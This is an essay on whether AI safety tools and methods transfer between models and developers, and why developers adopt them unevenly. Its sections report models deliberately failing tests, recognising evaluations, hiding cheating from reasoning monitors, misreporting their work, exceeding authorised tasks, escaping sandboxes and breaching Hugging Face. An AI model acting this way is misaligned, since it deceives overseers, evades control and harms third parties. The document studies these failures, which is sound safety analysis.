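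A direction from one model means nothing in another, because each model arranges its numbers differently and larger models usually have more of them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, therefore trained a translation between pairs of related models. If *x* is the smaller model's activation for some text, the translation estimates the larger model's activation *y* for the same text:

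*y* ≈ *xP* + *b*

Training finds the table of numbers *P* and the list of numbers *b* that make the estimates most accurate. Chen and colleagues also trained a translation from the larger model to the smaller one. In one test, they ran text through the early layers of the small model, translated the resulting activation into the large model's format, and ran the large model's remaining layers on it. In a second test, they translated the large model's activations into the small model's format and back. The results table shows how much each procedure increased the large model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

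| Models | Small to large | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million parameters | +27% | +4.7% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | +11% | +1.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion and 9 billion parameters | +39% | +13% |

In the small-to-large test, none of the combined models predicted text better than the small model did alone. The round trip raised the large Gemma model's error by 13%, which suggests that the small model had no equivalent for some of what the large one represented. This result is more worrying for safety research because if a dangerous concept appears only in the large model, researchers can't build a detector for it on the small one.

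On eight yes-or-no tasks, a simple probe that Chen and colleagues trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe they trained directly on the larger model. Steering transferred less reliably. They took vectors that changed the language of the smaller Gemma model's replies and applied them to the larger Gemma model, where they worked about as well as that model's own vectors for some languages but poorly for others.

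*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar tests on Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta. In most cases, steering vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own vectors did.

Researchers have to convert probes and steering vectors between models in opposite ways. Suppose a concept changes a number by 1 in model A and by 10 in model B. To use A's probe on B, they divide B's number by 10. To steer B with A's vector, they multiply the vector by 10. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies the same principle to whole activations, and finds that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between the average activations with and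 without the concept. A developer who receives a good detector may therefore need a different direction to change the behaviour it detects.

These translations work best between closely related models. Chen and colleagues used pairs of models trained on the same data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also focuses on models from one family, which divide text into the same units. A company that wanted to use a rival's steering vector would usually have neither advantage.

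### From one company's models to another's

In July 2026, Anthropic published a finding about Claude that researchers elsewhere soon tested on other models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model keeps a small set of concepts available for reasoning and for answering questions about its own thinking, and handles routine work, such as grammar, outside this set. They call the set a global workspace, after a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

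A tool called the Jacobian lens was used to find these concepts. For each layer, it calculates how a tiny change in the activation would affect the model's final layer, both for the current piece of text and for later ones, and averages the results over a thousand prompts. Applying this average to a new activation gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to say, whether or not it ever says them.

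In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish. In another experiment, Claude read invented search results, and the lens produced words such as "fake" and "injection" even when Claude had not voiced any suspicion. An auditor could use these words to notice what a model has concluded but not said.

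Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and did not know whether smaller ones would have an equally rich workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, received an early draft of their paper. He and two other researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic published the results with other experts' comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

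| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swap a concept and see whether the model's report changes | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Tell the model to think about something while doing another task | Moderate success |
| Look for a distinct group of workspace layers | Found, but less clearly separated |
| Identify concepts behind foreign words and misspellings | Succeeded |
| Identify the middle step of a two-step factual question | Unclear |
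| Identify planned rhymes and the steps of a sum | Failed |

The two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?", required identifying France before answering Paris. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping France for another country changed the answer more effectively than swapping Paris for another city, which is good evidence that Claude used the middle step. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. He thinks the failures with rhymes and sums may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

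He is convinced that the main finding holds on Qwen, but expects some finer details to differ between models. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) has since applied the mathematics of the lens to four open-source models. However, the evidence for a workspace in models from outside Anthropic still rests largely on one short replication.

Moving the lens to Qwen also led to a new finding. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the lens's output when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, including the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When Nanda's team suppressed them, Qwen recognised puns less often. Nanda calls the result preliminary.

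### From Transformers to other architectures

Researchers developed most interpretability methods on Transformers. If the methods depend on details of that design, a developer who adopts a different design could lose them all at once.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV, two designs that keep a running summary of the text. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters.

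The researchers first tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as accepting correction and flattering the user. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba, compared with 20 in a Transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Flattery and refusal barely changed in either model. The researchers also steered Mamba and RWKV through the models' running summaries of earlier text, which a Transformer does not have. Combining both kinds of steering had a slightly larger effect.

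The second method, the tuned lens, turns each layer's activation into a prediction of the next word. As in Transformers, the predictions improved from layer to layer.

To test the third method, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to give wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and right ones when Alice did. They then trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. The probes usually identified the right answer even though the model gave the wrong one. The better probes scored above 70%, where guessing scores 50%, even on questions harder than those used to train them.

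Paulo and colleagues had to calculate new steering vectors and train new lenses and probes, but they did not have to redesign the methods. One reason the methods transferred is that each layer in Mamba and RWKV, as in Transformers, adds its results to a running activation instead of replacing it. A design without that feature would be a harder test of the methods.

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) examines a larger change, from a language model to an image generator. It describes how to find a safety direction in the language model using pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, then learn a translation to the image generator using only harmless prompts. Developers could use this method even if they could not or would not collect unsafe examples from the image generator.

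### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few patterns from a large dictionary, in the hope that each pattern corresponds to one concept. Unlike an ordinary probe, which researchers train to detect a concept they have already chosen, it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are expensive, though, because every model needs its own, and often one for each layer.

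Translating an existing autoencoder can reduce the computation needed to train one for a new model. Chen and colleagues translated an autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one and continued training it. It reached high accuracy with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch. Without the extra training, translated autoencoders were clearly worse than ones made for the larger model.

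Whether the tool is worth moving is less clear. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including harmful requests disguised in new ways. They expected detectors based on a few meaningful patterns to work better on these unfamiliar prompts.

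An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used one pattern from a sparse autoencoder could not learn the training examples. One that used about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

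Other results count against sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could match them at tasks such as detecting faults in a dataset. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested them on artificial data whose correct patterns were known in advance, and they recovered only 9% of those patterns.

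Smith and colleagues still find sparse autoencoders useful for exploring an unexplained failure. But many groups adopted the autoencoders before anyone carefully compared them with methods that need fewer resources, so wide use is poor evidence that a method is the best available.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the results of an attempt to train models not to scheme. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against deception and trained them to think about the principles before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately failing a test after reading that a high score would prevent the model's release.

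The training cut the rate of covert actions about thirtyfold in two related models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though OpenAI had to train each model separately.

However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this belief, and more when the researchers removed it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts covertly in 2% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, the same as o3's, but its rate in real work could be 2%. If later models recognise tests more often, the same low score will be weaker evidence of honesty.

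The Jacobian lens might help detect this. In an evaluation that gave Claude a chance to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues found the words "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace. When they suppressed such words, Claude sometimes showed malicious behaviour it had otherwise concealed. Nanda is cautious about this result because suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, and that alone could change what it does next.

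The improvement has not continued in OpenAI's later models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

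One cause may be a conflict between two training goals. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and train them with rewards for correct behaviour.

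The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it measured how often models in simulated cybersecurity tasks attacked a software supplier they had no permission to target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of zero for GPT-5.5 (on a smaller set of tests), 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the models might have behaved differently if they had not suspected they were in a simulation. The figures count completed attacks, so they also rise when a model becomes more skilled.

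It is not publicly known whether GPT-6.1 Astra received the 2025 anti-scheming training. The method may have failed on a more capable model, other training may have undone it, or OpenAI may not have used it. Even so, OpenAI had helped develop the method and had full access to its details and to the models, yet a year later it still had a model too deceptive to release.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

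A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitoring this text for misconduct is easy to extend to a new model, because a monitor that works on English text can check any model that reasons in English. But how much misconduct the monitor catches depends on how the developer built and trained the model being monitored.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning works at present. A Transformer can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces the next piece of text, so on long enough tasks it has to write down intermediate results. For example, if it can do three steps internally, it can't carry out a ten-step plan without leaving some record. On easier tasks it doesn't need to write anything down, but it often does because it learned to reason from human text.

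Both reasons could weaken. Nanda points out that larger models can do more steps internally, so the most worrying ones might not appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a developer rewards only correct answers, nothing in training keeps the model's reasoning readable. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can be worse. In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them.

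In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore cannot assume that monitoring will work as well on their next model as on their last. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability for each new model, publish the result and consider it when deciding how to train and release the model.

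Tools that read activations might replace some of what monitors lose. Nanda sees the Jacobian lens as a possible backup but warns that it might fail on models that reason in numbers instead of text, because long training could move their internal patterns away from human words.

### How much rework each method needed

General training recipes, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, have spread furthest. Each developer still has to collect its own judgements of its model's answers and rerun the training, and the method's known weaknesses carry over to the new model.

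In a newer method, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it to give thoughtful answers based on Anthropic's constitution. They then tested, without asking it to reflect, whether it would admit that it had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added to the model's workspace, the score rose to 0.22. Another company could substitute its own principles and tasks, but Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know how widely the method works.

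Evaluation software is easy to move, as several countries' safety institutes have shown by using Inspect, but the questions need more work. Nanda's team had to write new ones for Qwen, because a question about a two-step fact is useful only if the model can answer it and must use the middle step to do so. Developers also have to replace tests that new models recognise.

| Method | Move | What researchers had to redo | Result |
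|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Small to larger Pythia | Train a translation between the models | About as accurate as a new probe |
| Steering vector | Small to larger Gemma 2 | Train a translation | Good for some languages, poor for others |
| Sparse autoencoder | Small to larger Pythia | Train a translation, then continue training | Same quality for 30–50% less computation |
| Jacobian lens | Claude to Qwen | Calculate a new lens and write new tests | Main finding held, some tests failed |
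| Steering, tuned lens and probes | Transformers to Mamba and RWKV | Make new vectors, lenses and probes | Mostly worked, though some steering was weak |
| Anti-scheming training | Applied to both o3 and o4-mini | Train each model separately | Covert actions fell about thirtyfold |

Repeating a published procedure can take little time and computing. Nanda's team calculated its lens from 25 short prompts instead of a thousand. The team also made one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight specialised chips. An AI coding agent did much of the work, working from a copy of the paper.

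Checking the result was harder, because Nanda struggled to confirm that the agent had written the tests correctly. He advises other researchers to examine individual answers as well as the scores. A developer who skips this work might have a lens that produces plausible words without revealing the model's internal computation.

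## From one discovery to every developer: the adoption problem

A method that transfers easily still protects nobody until developers use it. If a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, every developer able to build such a system has to adopt the method and apply it correctly. The chance that they all do so falls quickly as the number of developers grows.

### Discovery and adoption in one formula

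Suppose researchers find a working alignment method with probability *D*. There are *n* developers able to cause a catastrophe, and each implements the method correctly with probability *a*. If they succeed or fail independently, and the world is safe only if all of them succeed, then:

probability of safety = *D* × *a*ⁿ

*D* is the best-shot part of the problem because only one team needs to succeed. The rest is the weakest-link part, where a single developer's failure is enough to make the whole effort fail.

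| Chance of discovery (*D*) | Chance that each developer adopts (*a*) | Safety with 5 developers | Safety with 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 48% | 41% |

The two improvements help about equally when there are five developers, but better adoption helps far more when there are twenty. Even if the discovery were certain to be made, the chance of safety would be only 12% with twenty developers who each had a 90% chance of adopting it.

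The comparison is a little unfair to research, because the change in *a* removes nine-tenths of the failures to adopt, while the change in *D* removes only three-fifths of the failures to discover. If a funder could halve either kind of failure, the chance that five developers all adopt a discovery would be 44% with the improvement in research and 39% with the improvement in adoption. With twenty developers, the figures are 9% and 18%. Improving adoption is the better choice when there are eight or more developers. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the cost of changing them matters as much as the effect.

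Developers who expect others to be careless also have less reason to be careful. If there is a 90% chance that all the others will succeed, a developer who raises its own chance from 90% to 99% makes it 8.1 percentage points more likely that everyone succeeds. If that chance is only 30%, the same improvement adds 2.7 points.

Varian's weakest-link case is more extreme, because effort beyond that of the least careful actor has no effect, so everyone stops where that actor stops. Suppose each developer values success at 10 and the chance of success follows the same curve as in the earlier example of a lone provider. If effort costs each of them 1 per unit, they accept a 10% chance of failure, which is also the best level for the group. Adding more identical developers changes nothing. But if a developer joins whose effort costs 4 per unit, it will accept a 40% chance of failure, and everyone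 else will match it. With three ordinary developers and this one, the best failure rate for the group would be 17.5%.

So free riding is less of a problem for adoption than for funding research. The danger is that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one finds safety expensive or doesn't value it much.

### Where the formula may be too pessimistic

Developers may fail for the same reasons. If they all work from one published description, its quality could determine whether they all succeed or all fail. In the extreme case, either all developers adopt the method correctly or none do, so the chance of safety is 45% however many there are. Weaker correlation also matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared problem makes every developer fail, and that developers otherwise fail independently, with each one's overall chance of success still 90%. With twenty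 developers, the chance of safety is then 16% instead of 6%.

A given number of adoption failures does less damage if they happen together. The opposite was true in the search for a method, where shared weaknesses were harmful because funders needed only one approach to succeed.

A developer that lags behind may also be less dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider two versions of a race to build advanced AI. In their main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so they multiply the developers' chances of not causing one, as the formula above does. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and a 99% chance of building a safe system, while its only rival has a 70% chance of building a safe one. The chance of avoiding a disaster is then 69% if either developer can cause one,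 and 93% if only the winner can.

Which version is more realistic depends on what makes a system dangerous. If an AI has to be more capable than every other AI to seize control, a developer a year behind the leader poses little threat. But if an AI only has to reach some fixed level of capability, that developer's system will become dangerous a year after the leader's.

Aligned systems might also protect people from unaligned ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before an unsafe system exploits them. If they stopped 80% of the catastrophes that failures to adopt would otherwise cause, the chance of safety would rise from 30% to 45% with five developers and from 6% to 33% with twenty. With perfect protection, one developer's success would be enough, and alignment would be a best-shot good like the asteroid defence.

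This is the most important objection to the formula, but its weight is hard to judge. A software company can distribute a fix within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Defenders also need enough time with the safe system before a comparable unsafe one appears. The objection implies that adoption is more urgent for the leading developers and slightly less urgent for everyone else.

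### The alignment tax

Developers may not adopt a published method because of the alignment tax, which Jensen and colleagues call a safety tax and include in their model.

Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race. For example, if one of two developers has a system that performs twice as well as the other's, it wins two times in three. Each developer's performance and safety are:

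performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^β

odds of no disaster = *A* × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β set how fast each of the two kinds of spending produces results. The size of the tax depends on θ. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of causing no disaster, or odds of 19 to 1, and its developer doubles its performance without spending more on safety. If θ is 1, the odds halve and the chance falls to 90.5%. If θ is 0, the chance stays at 95%. If θ is −1, the odds double and the chance rises to 97.4%.

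When θ is high, each developer can have a reason to neglect safety even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of computing, θ is 1, and both α and β are 0.5. A developer that splits its computing equally between performance and safety has a 95% chance of causing no disaster. If it puts 80 units into performance and 20 into safety, that chance falls to 90.5%, but its system performs better. The winner receives 100 if neither developer causes a disaster, and each loses 50 if either does.

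| Split between performance and safety | Chance of disaster | First developer's payoff | Second developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 50–50 | 9.8% | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| First chooses 80–20, second 50–50 | 14.0% | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| Both choose 80–20 | 18.1% | 31.9 | 31.9 |

The first developer gains by switching to 80–20. The second then has to switch too, because staying at 50–50 would give it a payoff of 30.9 instead of 31.9. Both end up with lower payoffs and almost twice the original risk, even though both know how to build the safer system.

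Cheaper computing can make this worse. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in the example above. Developers then buy more computing for both safety and performance, but the better performance adds danger faster than the extra safety spending reduces it.

They also find that one developer can afford a high level of safety if it alone gets computing so cheaply that its rivals can hardly compete. A smaller price advantage may only intensify the race. These results depend on how quickly safety improves with computing power, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on this than on performance. They leave out staff and data, which developers may find harder to buy than computing.

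The alignment tax matters when funders choose what to research. Suppose one method has a 60% chance of working but is expensive, so each developer has only an 80% chance of adopting it. Another has a 40% chance of working but is cheap, so each developer has a 98% chance of adopting it. With one developer, the expensive method gives a 48% chance of safety and the cheap one gives 39%. With five developers who decide independently and must all adopt the method, the figures are 20% and 36%. In Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification had few weaknesses, but they were also the two most vulnerable to developers rejecting them because of the tax.

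### Why a willing developer may still fail

A developer may accept the cost and still lack the people to do the work. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the most robust safeguards it tested against misuse, such as refusals to help make weapons, took more than a year of steady investment. A smaller company could copy the design much faster than it could train a comparable team. Some methods also need computing power for as long as the developer uses them. If a second model checks everything the first one does and needs a tenth as much computation, every task takes about 10% more computation.

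Published descriptions often leave out information a developer needs. A training method may work only with a particular mixture of data or at a particular stage of training, and the inventors may not mention either. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports very large differences in how much companies disclose about their models in general. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI scored 14. A developer can release a model's parameters without explaining how it trained them, and DeepSeek and Meta scored low despite releasing open-weight models.

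Distrust can also hinder adoption, since a company that publishes a safety method may be a rival with an interest in exaggerating its results. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers noted that almost no leading company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Other developers therefore have to trust the inventor or repeat the tests themselves. Chinese and American companies might also fear hidden flaws in each other's monitoring software. But training with human feedback spread from American research to Chinese developers, so distrust is probably less of an obstacle when a developer can rebuild the method and check it.

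Companies with plenty of skilled staff can also rush. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them adequately. Outside testers often get little time, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They depend on companies to volunteer access to unreleased models, so they "have to stay on their good side", as one person told Axios. Testers who will need access again may be reluctant to demand more time.

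The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached agreed danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

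Developers do sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. However, it stopped after its agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions, when the danger of continuing was unusually clear.

### What nine developers do

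The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the results overall and for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

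| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Published its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
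| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will identify dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do about them. The four developers without one could easily write their own, since other companies' frameworks are public, but they have not done so. This suggests that many developers would also fail to adopt a more demanding method. Companies that have frameworks don't always make them binding. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking the danger levels in its framework to decisions about releasing a model.

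The failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, so no single government can deal with all of them.

The grades are a rough guide. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies said about themselves. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A company with good practices that it kept private would score badly, and a company that published good policies but ignored them might score too well. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. But the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is probably too large for differences in disclosure alone to explain.

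If adoption follows the same pattern, the laggards matter most. Suppose three developers each have a 99% chance of adopting a method correctly, the other six each have an 80% chance, and *D* is still 0.5. The chance of safety is then 12.7%. Making adoption certain at the first three raises that only to 13.1%, while increasing each of the other six developers' chances to 90% raises it to 25.8%.

Tests of the models themselves also show large differences. FAR.AI found that the cost of bypassing four leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, although the defences some models lacked were public and other developers already used them. These safeguards protect against misuse, so the result provides little evidence about hidden goals, but it is direct evidence that developers leave published safety methods unused.

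The AI safety company Gray Swan has since tested how often models exploit loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

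A company can therefore do well on one problem and badly on another, or apply a method to its most advanced model and neglect a cheaper one. If so, *n* should count the dangerous models in use, so a company that releases four of them has four chances to fail. The tracker doesn't show why the rates differ. Google may have lacked a good method for Gemini 3.8 Flash, or it may have accepted the fault to save time or money.

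### Open-weight models and the four-month lag

Adoption is harder to secure when developers release their models' parameters. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of these things. Users can also retrain the model and weaken its alignment, deliberately or by accident.

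All the developers that the Future of Life Institute found to have no safety framework are known for open-weight models. In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the most likely to cheat on tasks, and they were generally easier to manipulate than closed models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed hidden malicious instructions in 94.3% of tests, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it is also developing new tests with Nvidia.

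Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter points out that a business running an open-weight model on its own computers needs the model to be reasonably aligned from the start. The original developer is best placed to do this, since many users will never add their own safety training. Closed models can be just as bad, as the results for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model with the same ability might appear in May. A company that found the problem in February and published a solution in March would leave other developers two months to adopt it. After that, unsafe copies could circulate indefinitely. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities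 its agents had used to break through security controls.

Open release could also make *n* much larger, because everyone who runs a modified copy becomes another possible point of failure. If a hundred operators each independently had a 99% chance of using a method correctly, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. This probably overstates the danger for now. Most users have too little computing power to run thousands of copies of a capable model. They also often use the same unmodified version, so their failures would not be independent. Open-weight models also help adoption, because outside researchers can test a new safety method on them without asking permission.

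### How long it took OpenAI to extend its own monitoring

OpenAI's use of chain-of-thought monitoring shows that adoption can be slow even at a company that helped to develop a method. OpenAI researchers published experiments with it in March 2025. By the summer of 2026, the company had been monitoring its models' reasoning for some time, but mainly when employees used them for coding.

Training and evaluations had less protection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested on their skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that would have stopped them from attempting the tasks. In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said that the company was still extending monitoring, aiming to cover every use of a model connected to tools. OpenAI estimated that its latest monitoring system would have alerted the security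 team more than a day before the break-in.

Monitoring was also incomplete outside these tests. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the monitors could check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents that OpenAI ran internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If misconduct is equally likely everywhere, monitoring 90% of the traffic misses a tenth of the misconduct. The share missed could be higher, because the unmonitored work may include the most unusual and dangerous experiments.

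OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, beginning with probes that read a model's internal activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and actions, and agents investigate suspicious cases before people decide how to respond. By the end of October, OpenAI said the system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal use of its Codex coding tool, and most uses of other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

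It therefore took OpenAI about 19 months to go from its published experiments to nearly full coverage of its most capable models, and much of the expansion came after a serious incident. That is far longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is four months. Another company might move faster by learning from OpenAI's mistakes, but it might also not act until it has a serious incident of its own.

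Full coverage would not guarantee safety either. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". When a model reached the live internet during training in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. A more capable model might do serious damage in that time.

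### When safety pays

Learning from human feedback spread much more easily because it made models more useful and easier to sell. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ is low or even negative when customers want only safe systems. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but often crashed. Customers also prefer a chatbot that follows instructions and rarely insults them, so developers had a reason to pay for human feedback even if they didn't care about alignment.

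However, customers can't easily see progress on the most severe risks, as Guest and colleagues pointed out. A company may therefore adopt human feedback to make its model pleasant and stop there, as the excessive flattery of GPT-4o showed. Widespread use of a method is weak evidence that developers have adopted it fully and correctly.

Monitoring brings in less income and adds to the cost of every task. It may prevent an expensive accident, but a company that has never had one can easily underestimate the risk. OpenAI saw the cost of an accident in the Hugging Face incident. Its competitors saw the incident but did not bear that cost, and they may conclude either that they need better monitoring or that their own systems are safer.

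If an alignment breakthrough also makes models more reliable at long and difficult tasks, companies will probably copy it within months and many customers will demand it. But if its only benefit is to prevent a rare catastrophe, the developers with the least money, the smallest safety teams or the greatest fear of falling behind have the strongest reasons to leave it out.

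## Ways to secure adoption, from the smallpox vaccine to AI law

The smallpox vaccine, coded locks for nuclear weapons and the three-point seat belt each began with a discovery that many other people had to adopt, and each worked long before most of them used it. The ways governments and inventors shortened that delay suggest what might help an alignment method spread.

### From a vaccine in 1798 to eradication in 1980

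Edward Jenner announced a successful smallpox vaccine in 1798, but the World Health Assembly did not declare the disease eradicated until May 1980, 182 years later. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, the disease was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year in 1966.

Part of the delay was technical. Health workers had to keep the early vaccines cold, and laboratories couldn't produce large amounts of a reliable freeze-dried version until the early 1950s. Money was short too. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal for a global campaign in 1959, but spent only about $0.5 million a year on it in the early 1960s. Vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would have cost about $98 million.

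Some countries also reported high vaccination coverage without stopping smallpox. Parts of India reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks, because vaccinators filled their quotas by repeatedly vaccinating the same schoolchildren and missed children who were not at school. A regulator who counted how many AI models had received an alignment method could similarly overestimate how much it had reduced risk if developers applied it mainly to their least dangerous models.

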